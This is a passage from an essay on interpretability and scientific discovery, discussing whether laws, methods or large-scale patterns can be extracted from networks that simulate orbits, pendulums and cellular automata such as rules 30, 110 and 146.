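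Using the planets' known masses in the solar system study would have given the answer away, so Lemos and colleagues had the network learn them. They gave each body one adjustable number, and the network divided the total force on the body by that number. After training, these numbers matched the true masses with an average error of 9.1%. The error fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the force network with Newton's formula and fitted the masses again. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as small moons, because changing their masses would barely change any of the observed motions.

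These masses were new information to the network, and in an unfamiliar planetary system they would be new to astronomers too. They would help predict the path of any comet passing through that system, but not what happens around another star. Knowledge of a hidden state can therefore be useful without being general.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Lemos and colleagues designed their network with a component for forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary transformer would come to rely on Newtonian gravity without such a component. They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, with either a week or six months between observations. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the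 variation in new orbits.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small amount of data) to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already used forces to predict motion should need only a few examples. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this one still predicted the rest badly.

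The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and ran a symbolic search on its predictions for five samples of systems. The search found a different formula each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single law.

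However, the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each one followed a simple ellipse around its sun. The network could in principle have predicted the orbits by working out the ellipse, without simulating motion or calculating forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that transformers can do this. They first identified a flaw in the original setup, which had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols. The network had to learn which symbols were close together in space, and had done so only roughly. In their new experiments, they used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep long rollouts stable.

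Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could use. A network limited to the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (probes explained 99.9% of its variation) but the shape of the ellipse less well. With 100 positions, probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. This network, which had learned ellipses, also predicted more accurately, because a long history made it less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the network from which Newton's law is harder to extract.

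In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this test may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a simple probe on the original network without altering it. In unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuning data included only one value for the star's mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance as it adapted.

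Fine-tuning can also mislead by teaching a network something the original did not contain. On simulated supernovae, the original networks predicted poorly and the probe found nothing, but a fine-tuned network estimated the total internal energy fairly well, presumably because it had learned to do so from the fine-tuning data.

The objection weakens Vafa and colleagues' negative result, but it doesn't establish that the network had Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues ran a symbolic search on the probe's output, they obtained a term proportional to 1/*r*² plus an extra expression involving the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law has only the 1/*r*² term, multiplied by both masses. The researchers also had to train the probe on true forces, so they needed to know what they were looking for.

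The probe also does not show that the network used the force to predict orbits. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and found that a probe could recover the pendulum's energy perfectly. They then replaced the energy value in the activations with the value from a different run, changing nothing else. The next-state prediction did not respond to the change (correlation −0.01). They also trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, and that output followed the swapped energy closely (0.97). The conclusion that the network did not use the energy to predict the next state is provisional, because the network may hold other copies of it. Swapping forces in the same way would test the orbit networks better than a probe alone.

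The transformer's 99.99% accuracy in predicting orbits therefore did not show that it was simulating gravity, or that anyone could extract the law of gravity from it. This is another reason to doubt that step 3 of the argument from simulation follows from steps 1 and 2. It also means, for microscope AI, that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it.

### The method of taking steps

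The method is the part of a simulator that people most easily overlook. The stone predictor took 400 steps and was still 20 centimetres off, because it used the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. A better method uses the average of the speeds at the start and end. With one-second steps, the speeds are 0, 9.8, 19.6, 29.4 and 39.2 metres per second, so the stone falls 4.9, 14.7, 24.5 and 34.3 metres in successive steps. The total is 78.4 metres, which is exactly right. The rule and the state are the same as before. This method is exact only when the acceleration is constant, but it makes many other simulations more accurate too.

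A network could contain a method like this that nobody has thought of. In half of the sequences in Vafa and colleagues' experiment, the positions were six months apart. The simple method for the stone would fail over a step that long, because it would move a planet on a circular one-year orbit in a straight line for π times its orbital radius, leaving it 3.3 times as far from its sun as it should be. A network that gets this right must either take smaller steps internally or use some fact about whole orbits. Astronomers already know how to jump ahead on an ellipse. If a network made accurate predictions over large time steps for a system where astronomers can't yet do this, it would be worth examining to find out how.

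To extract the method, a researcher would treat the network's update as a function of the state and the size of the time step. They would measure how the error grows as the step gets longer, compare the update with those of known methods, and look for a formula that describes the difference. The main test would be whether the formula also allows larger steps in a conventional simulation of another system. Internò and colleagues give a reason to expect some resemblance to known methods. In many scientific models, the network computes a change and adds it to the current state, as simple stepping methods do. This similarity in form doesn't establish what the trained network computes. Cranmer, Lemos, Kalabalık and their colleagues all extracted forces or energies, not methods, so this possibility is much less tested than the others.

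If rule 30 is irreducible, no method can skip most of its rows, but a method could still reduce the work by a constant factor. An ordinary computer can operate on 64 bits at once, so it can update 64 cells together and reach row 1,000 with about 16,000 block updates instead of a million single ones. The same technique works for all 256 elementary automata. It doesn't count as a shortcut under the definitions in "When a process has no shortcut", but it is useful for large simulations.

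### Laws and consequences

The argument from simulation conflates two kinds of knowledge involved in the orbit experiments, knowledge of a law and knowledge of its consequences. A law determines how a system changes from one moment to the next, and its consequences are everything that follows when the system runs. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) illustrates the difference with the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions to within a small fraction of a degree. Newton found the law that produces the ellipses, and that law also covered moons and comets.

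People can know a law without knowing its consequences, and vice versa. Kepler knew consequences without the law, and the network that fitted ellipses also captured only consequences. Someone who reads rule 30's eight-entry table out of a network knows the law completely, but not the colour of the centre cell in row 1,000. Burtsev's transformer was in much the same position when it received the rule as an input.

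Finding a new consequence of a known law can still be a discovery. Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network on a simulation of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. The simulation used the known law of gravity. The network estimated how much extra matter surrounds each of about 216,000 clumps, given the clumps nearby. Symbolic distillation produced a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. When the researchers removed the densest regions from the training data, the formula was also more accurate than the network in those regions. However, this network did not simulate anything. It learned a relationship between clumps at a single moment, so it contained a summary that the researchers could extract.

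The argument from simulation rules out extracting consequences from the model, but not laws, since step 4 grants that the model contains the transition rule. If people wrote the rule, as with an automaton or a network trained to imitate an existing physics simulator, reading it back adds nothing, and the argument's conclusion is close to right, except about hidden states and methods. If nobody knows the rule, the conclusion is too strong, because anyone who extracted it could learn how the system works in every case, including cases outside the training data, and could combine the rule with other knowledge, as Newton's successors did.

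The law might not make prediction easier. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses because the motion of two bodies has a formula. After Lemos and colleagues extracted the law of gravity from their network, they still had to calculate the planets' paths one step at a time.

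## Patterns in the simulated world that the model does not represent

Someone who has extracted a system's rule may still want to know what the rule leads to without running it for every new case. According to step 5 of the argument, a simulator can't help with this, because it contains no summary to read. The main reply is that a process can behave simply on a large scale even if its details can only be found by running it. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a tyre, for example, but the pressure rises predictably as the tyre warms up. A pattern like this is a fact about the simulated system, so people could discover it even if no part of the simulator represents it.

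### Merging cells into blocks

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea by trying to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. Coarse-graining replaces detailed states with summaries that follow a rule of their own. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a block size *N* and divide the row into blocks of *N* cells. A block can have 2ᴺ patterns.
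2. For every possible trio of neighbouring blocks, run the rule for *N* steps and record the new pattern of the middle block. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so no other block can affect the result in that time.
3. Choose a projection, which assigns a summary value (such as black or white) to each block pattern. This step discards information, because different patterns share a value.
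4. Check that trios with the same three summary values always give the middle block the same new value. If they don't, try another projection or block size.

If the check succeeds, the summary values follow a rule of their own. Running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and applying the new rule once:

```
P( f applied N times to the row )  =  g( P(row) )     for every row
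```

Here *f* is the original rule, *P* is the projection and *g* is the coarse rule.

Rule 146 turns a cell black for the patterns 001, 100 and 111, and white for the other five. Its behaviour looks random. Take blocks of three cells, and count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black:

```
          cells of rule 146        blocks
step 0    000 111 111 111 000      0 1 1 1 0
step 1    001 011 111 110 100
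step 2    010 001 111 100 010
step 3    101 010 111 010 101      0 0 1 0 0
```

In this example, a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black before. The blocks follow rule 128, which turns a cell black for the pattern 111 and white otherwise.

It holds for every starting row because rule 146 can produce three adjacent black cells only from five adjacent black cells. Each new black cell needs the pattern 001, 100 or 111 in the previous row, and the patterns for neighbouring cells overlap by two cells. The pattern after 001 must begin with 01, but neither 010 nor 011 produces black. The pattern after 100 could only be 001, which rules out a third black cell. That leaves 111 three times, which takes five black cells. A black block therefore requires five adjacent black cells one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier, which is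 three whole blocks.

The same projection fails with blocks of two. After two steps, the middle block of 00 11 00 becomes 11, while the middle block of 01 11 00 becomes 00. Both trios are summarized as white, black, white, so no rule based on the summaries alone could predict the result.

Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, because a run of black blocks loses one block from each end at every step. A solid stretch of 3,000 black cells in rule 146 is 1,000 blocks long, so we can tell without simulating it that it will disappear after 500 block steps, or 1,500 ordinary ones.

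However, the summary leaves out most of what rule 146 does. If each cell of the starting row is equally likely to be black or white, one block in 8 is black at first, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. From then on the summary is almost entirely white, while the cells keep changing in a seemingly random way.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can discard. The first kind is differences between blocks that die out within a few steps, so merging those blocks loses nothing in the long run. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, their longer follow-up paper, found that such merging can eliminate about 32% of the patterns of 11-cell blocks in rule 146. But the rule remains as complicated as before. The reduction to rule 128 discards the second kind, differences that keep affecting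 the cells. Replacing one white block with another can change cells any distance away, given enough steps, but it never changes the colour of a block. Coarse-graining can turn a complicated rule into a simple one only by discarding details of this second kind.

Some summaries correspond to ordinary concepts. In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, black cells are cars that move one place to the right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of two cells and kept only the number of cars in each. The result is a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

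### What the 240 successes show

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. This suggests that most complicated rules behave simply on a large scale, but the method also counts summaries that contain almost no information as successes.

Rule 110, which is universal, reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white. The reduction divides the row into blocks of five cells and counts a block as black if it is 01010 and white otherwise. A starting row may contain 01010, but rule 110 can never produce it, so after one block step every block is white and stays white. This summary is always correct, but it shows only that each block has one of the other 31 patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the example as trivial.

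The same trick works for any rule that has an unreachable pattern. Only 30 of the 256 rules can produce every pattern, so the other 226 reduce to rule 0 at some block size. Fourteen of the 30 are rules like rule 150 or their negatives, which have shortcuts anyway. The remaining 16 are the same 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. Rule 30 has no unreachable patterns because a cell's own colour and its right neighbour's determine whether it takes its left neighbour's colour or the reverse. To find a row that leads to any given pattern, we can choose the two rightmost cells freely and work out the others from right to left.

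The 240 figure therefore doesn't measure how often a complicated rule has a useful summary. The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 is better evidence for the reply than that total, although nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

Universal automata can also have slightly more informative summaries. Israeli and Goldenfeld examined a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton. Its designers had left part of its rule table blank. If the blank entries are filled in so that they leave a cell unchanged, the automaton reduces to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. This summary shows where three kinds of permanent structure are and leaves out everything more complicated. An irreducible automaton with a simple part is also easy to build. If each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, anyone interested only in the digits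 can ignore the letters.

Later searches have not found a summary for rule 30. Searching is hard because, with two summary colours, the number of projections to try grows from 16 for blocks of two cells to 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided checking them all by assigning a colour to one block pattern at a time and abandoning a partial assignment as soon as it led to a contradiction. Their program ran on an ordinary laptop and covered every reduction of one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new reductions, but none for the 16 rules that had failed before. Most of the new reductions were to rule 0, rule 255 (which turns everything black) or rule 204 (under which nothing changes). Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no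 coarse-graining at any block size, so a larger search might still succeed.

Some evidence suggests that more automata can be coarse-grained at larger scales. *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale, because the rule table for large blocks is enormous but far from random. For blocks of two cells, the table takes 128 bits, all determined by the 8 bits of the original rule. About a third of the elementary rules had a two-colour summary at this block size, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not prove the general claim, and part of their evidence consists of unreachable patterns like 01010.

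Their method also requires the number of steps to equal the block size. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (2019) relaxes this requirement for a related family of automata, so a failed search rules out only the kind of summary the researchers looked for.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram expects every irreducible process to contain endless pockets of reducibility, and he thinks science has mostly worked inside them. He suggests that AI could help people find more. In one of his illustrations, a cloud of points looks random until someone turns it to the right angle and sees obvious regularities.

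But a process could have infinitely many pockets without having a useful one. At every block size that Israeli and Goldenfeld examined, rule 110 had new unreachable patterns that contained no shorter ones. Each is a permanent fact about the rule that takes little computation to use. Together they save some work, since after the first few steps a program can ignore every table entry that involves an unreachable block. For blocks of 21 cells, this shrinks the table to about 3% of its size. But the saving at any given block size is a constant factor, which Wolfram calls "superficial reducibility".

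Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that scientists rarely need full precision has a similar limitation, because lower precision helps only if it makes the quantity they want to know predictable.

### The missing read-out map

A network that runs rule 146 cell by cell needs activations for the cells but not for blocks of cells. A researcher could easily add a unit that sums three neighbouring cells and responds only when the total is three, but nothing in the network would lead the researcher to choose this way of dividing three-cell patterns into black and white over the 253 others.

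The network lacks a read-out map, a function from a model's internal state to a concept that people use. Wentworth makes this point in *Alignment By Default* with a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The model contains all the information about the trees, just as the physical forest does. But someone looking for a tree in it still needs to know which arrangements of molecules count as a tree, and the model's ability to predict the forest doesn't provide that.

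Many real networks have simple read-out maps for trees, such as the activation of one neuron or a direction in activation space. Wentworth says this is because these networks lack the capacity to track molecules and have to summarise. The lack of a simple map is therefore a problem with detailed simulators in particular. He warns that even a simple map might be hard to recognise if people don't know what kind of thing they are looking for.

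Without a read-out map, researchers have to study the simulated world as they would any other system, using the model as a source of data. Israeli and Goldenfeld worked this way. They knew every rule completely, so there was nothing left to interpret, but they still had to search for summaries by trial and error. Such a search can depend heavily on luck. Song and Grochow describe a search that needed only 60 comparisons because it happened to start with the right block pattern, while other starting points had taken hundreds of thousands.

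An ecologist with a perfect forest simulator could do things that are impossible in a real forest. They could record every molecule, or rerun the same year with one tree removed. They could also build two forests that match tree for tree but differ in their molecules, and check whether the trees develop the same way, which is the test that coarse-graining requires. If the simulator were imperfect, they would also have to check every pattern against the real forest, since the pattern might come from the simulator's errors.

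So step 5 is wrong if it means that a simulator can't help anyone gain transferable insight. The step holds in the weaker sense that the insight comes from running experiments on the model rather than from finding it already written in the weights or activations. These experiments require interpretability tools only if some of the states are hidden inside the network.

### A model that predicts with quantum fields

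AI safety researchers have argued over an extreme version of the forest model, in which a language model predicts text by using quantum field theory to simulate the physical world, including the people in it. Nobody could run such a model. The example is meant as a worst case, in which a model's internal variables have nothing in common with human concepts.

One side argues that the model already contains a reliable map from fields to human language, because it still has to output words. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it must simulate the philosopher and then decode the word from the fields. Training tests this decoding on every word, so the model must have become good at it. It could presumably also predict how people would answer questions about their own concepts, such as whether they would count something as part of a company.

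The other side replies that training only checks whether the output matches the recorded text, and many physical quantities match it equally well. The model might decode what the philosopher believes, the sound waves in one part of the room, or the state of the transistors that store the book. These lead to the same outputs during training but to different ones once the philosopher has left the room or someone has overwritten the computer's memory, and some of those outputs may correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

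This sounds to the first side like an ordinary failure to generalise that people could avoid by always having someone present to check. The second side answers that an ordinary failure would produce a wrong prediction, whereas this model could predict every physical event correctly and still decode the wrong thing. Experimenters also can't easily test what happens when they are absent.

Rule 146 is a small example of the second side's worry. Suppose one map labels a three-cell block black if all its cells are black, and another labels it black if its middle cell is black. The two maps always agree on rows made only of solid blocks, such as step 0 in the example above, so checking only those rows would not reveal the difference. By step 3, the first map gives 0 0 1 0 0 and the second gives 0 1 1 1 0, and only the first map follows rule 128.

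The first side is right that the model must contain some decoder, but it decodes into words. It doesn't provide a map from fields to trees or beliefs that a researcher could apply directly to the model's internal state. Asking the model what people would call a tree might work well, but that means relying on its outputs, which microscope AI is supposed to avoid.

### Maps that can find anything

A researcher could try to train the missing map, but a powerful map, such as a probe that applies rule 30 itself, can perform the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network.

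Intervening on the network does not remove this danger. In causal abstraction, the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and looks in the network for the algorithm's intermediate variables. An invertible map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a particular variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from a run on another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The score measures how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

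*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task gets a perfect score on almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses the information that distinguishes inputs, and that some activations at each layer produce each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, each input produces different activations, so a map can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can choose activations that produce the right output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

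They also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm scored 100% even on untrained models with random weights.

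*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims about what a system computes become trivial. Philosophers expected that requiring the right causes and effects would solve this. The theorem shows that causal requirements are not enough when the map is unrestricted.

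Geiger and colleagues nonetheless accept that a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it with such a map, since the map lets someone control the network's output. But they hold that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs or after further training.

### What makes a map informative

One restriction, set before looking at the results, is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't carry out a long computation. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the language model's ability did, and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. They can also miss information that a network stores. Geiger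 and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can recover. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Testing on new cases rules out many of the maps that perform the computation themselves instead of finding it in the network. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. Geiger and colleagues would also vary the task. If a network has a general method for judging whether two pairs match, a map found with shapes and faces should also work with arrows. Another check is to compare the result with that of a random network, as Jenner and colleagues did for chess.

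Coarse-graining meets several of these requirements. Its condition has the same form as the test for causal abstraction, with the swap of one white block for another as the intervention. The condition must hold for every starting row. The map depends only on *N* cells at one moment, so it can't itself run a long simulation.

Yet the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 passes all these tests and reveals almost nothing. A summary must also distinguish outcomes that somebody cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which summaries are consistent, and people choose among them according to their interests. An ecologist using the forest simulator would have to decide that trees were worth tracking before any test could confirm that their state this year predicts their state next year.

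## Explaining a single prediction made by simulation

Even without a summary of the whole system, a person may want to know why a model made one particular prediction. Suppose a network applies rule 30 to a starting row for a thousand steps and predicts that the centre cell is black. The trace of its computation on that input is always available as a complete explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Anyone who doubts the result can check each of the million cell updates against the rule table.

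They also think that such explanations are usually poor, being neither concise nor illuminating. Yet the trace perfectly meets their proposed standard for mechanistic interpretability, that the intermediate states in an explanation should closely match the network's activations at each layer, because the trace is a list of those activations. A good explanation therefore needs something besides a match with the network.

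### How much checking an explanation saves

One way to judge an explanation is by how much computation it saves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, and this brute-force proof consists of the network's traces on every input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove something similar with less computation.

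The researchers found the same method in all 151 networks. Each network has a single attention step, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The largest number therefore tends to dominate, and the network copies whatever it has attended to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. These are three of them, with the results averaged over the networks:

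| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main parts, so that inputs with at most three different numbers cover all the rest | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the way attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but it weakens the guarantee much more because the explanation it relies on is only approximately true of the networks. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, therefore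 recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

A proof must allow for the largest error that could come from whatever the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately. The combined error was small, but they could not rule out that the separate errors would reinforce each other, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up.

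The same problem arises in later work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate compact proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one set of elements. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error bound from the previous layers by the most that the layer could amplify an error, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer could double the error and added 0.01, the bound after ten layers would be 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

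A compact proof may also show a good understanding of the network without much understanding of what it predicts. Take the stack of 1,000 layers from "How a neural network simulates, and how to tell", each of which applies rule 30 exactly. We can prove the stack correct for all 2²⁰⁰¹ starting rows with 8,000 checks, by confirming that each layer handles the eight three-cell patterns correctly. If every layer does, the last row must be right. So "each layer applies rule 30" is an excellent explanation by this measure. But someone who has made all the checks still doesn't know the final colour of the centre cell for any particular starting row.

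For one input, the brute-force proof is a single run of the network. A method that routinely found the answer with much less work would be a shortcut for rule 30. Even a short proof might not explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone that a statement is true without showing why.

### Explaining an average

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, has built its research around such estimates. It used to call the reasoning behind them "heuristic" and now calls it "mechanistic". *Returning to ARC*, by the center's executive director, describes the goal as finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct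 bad behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each input is independently 1 half the time, so both inputs in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time. Treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The estimate is too low because it ignores that *x*₂ belongs to both pairs. The group uses "explanation" to mean advice of this kind, a description of structure that corrects an estimate.

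The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The group conjectures that for any kind of network there is an algorithm that does at least as well with the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's size. Because an explanation could otherwise just state the average, the conjecture requires one explanation to work for a range of questions about the network. The algorithm also may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If it runs a network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, it may count those hundred results but needs a structural reason to conclude anything about the other inputs.

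The group doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks. It also doesn't expect them to cover everything. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, of which only the first ten matter, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set those ten. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but there is no reason for the 49%, so the algorithm has to find that figure by running the circuit.

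For Rule 30, too, we can completely explain the average result without explaining why any particular starting row gives the result it does. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour, so changing the starting cell 1,000 places to the left of the centre always changes the centre cell's colour after 1,000 steps. We can sort all the starting rows into pairs that differ only in that far-left cell, and each pair gives one black centre cell and one white. Exactly half of all starting rows therefore produce a black centre cell, and we know this without running any of them.

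The trace may be the full explanation of a single prediction. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's programme, describes a principle that if something is true but a simple estimate makes it very unlikely, there must be a structural reason for it. A simple estimate gives the centre cell a probability of one half of being black, so the principle gives no grounds for expecting a reason beyond the trace.

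The group's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of each layer's activations in turn. They track the averages, then how pairs of activations vary together, then larger groups, for as long as the computing budget allows. They prove that, for a simplified class of networks with fixed depth and sufficient width *n*, their best method reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which rarely appear in samples.

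These networks are wide and shallow, while a long simulation is deep and applies the same rule at every step, as a recurrent network does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width. The Alignment Research Center has no comparable method for random recurrent networks and expects them to be much harder, because repeating the same weights allows far more structure to develop.

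### Running the simulation again with something changed

Someone who asks why this row ended in black can also run the simulation again from a slightly different start. Take three steps of rule 30 from a single black cell. Seven starting cells can affect the final centre cell:

```
cell      1 2 3 4 5 6 7
start     0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1      0 1 1 1 0
step 2        1 0 0
step 3          1
```

We can now flip each starting cell in turn and run the rule again. The lower line of the table does the same for a second row, 0101000, which differs from the first only in cell 2 and also ends in black (1):

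| Starting cell flipped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 0001000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 0101000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper line is enough to answer several ordinary "why" questions. The result depended on the middle cell being black and on cell 1 being white, since flipping either one alone would have made the result white. The nearest row with a different result is therefore one flip away. The result was still fairly robust, because the other five of the seven possible flips leave it unchanged.

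But these answers don't carry over to the second row, which differs from the first only in cell 2. Although flipping cell 2 didn't change the result, it changed which other cells mattered. In the second row, cell 3 makes a difference and cell 4, the black cell in the middle, doesn't. Someone who concluded from the first row that the centre ends black because cell 4 starts black would be wrong about the second. Only the answer for cell 1 holds for every row, and it comes from the pairing argument, which doesn't require a simulation.

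Flipping one cell at a time also misses combinations. In the first row, flipping cell 2 or cell 3 alone doesn't change the result, but flipping both turns it white. A more reliable answer is a sufficient set, a group of inputs that guarantees the result whatever the others are. For the first row, the colours of cells 1, 3, 4 and 5 are enough, and no three cells are. This explanation covers eight of the 128 possible rows, including the second, so it generalises slightly beyond the first row.

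*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds sets like this for neural networks, such as a set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies an image. Because checking the full network is slow, the method starts with a smaller, simplified network built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then gradually restores detail, which allows smaller sets. Nobody knows whether this would work for a long run of rule 30. Without such a method, proving that a set is sufficient when 100 cells are free requires trying 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

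Testing single flips is practical even for long runs. The centre cell of row 1,000 depends on 2,001 starting cells, and testing them all takes about two billion cell updates, which a computer can do easily. Testing every pair takes about two trillion. But the result is only a list of facts about one starting row, and a different starting row needs a new list.

How widely such answers apply depends on the system. If we rerun the stepping predictor for the falling stone from 101 metres instead of 100, the stone is one metre higher after four seconds. Adding a metre has the same effect when the stone starts at 102 metres or 500, so a few reruns are enough to suggest a general rule. Answers from a weather model probably apply less widely. Forecasters could find that a storm would have missed a city if the sea had been a degree cooler, and this might hold for similar storms, but they would have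 to rerun those storms to find out.

### Whether a derivation explains anything

Philosophers disagree about whether a long simulation explains its result. Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's small-scale rules and starting state. Many of his examples come from the Game of Life. Such a feature isn't mysterious, because each event in the simulation has an ordinary cause in the step before. Bedau considers this chain of causes the explanation, and he attributes the lack of a shorter explanation to the system itself rather than to a gap in our knowledge.

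Other philosophers expect an explanation to connect one case with others. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued in the 1970s and 1980s that science produces understanding through unification, by deriving many phenomena from few assumptions or with few patterns of argument. Rule 30 unifies its domain as well as any law could, because a table with eight entries, applied the same way each time, accounts for every cell of every row. On this view, the rule explains a great deal, and working through another trace adds almost nothing.

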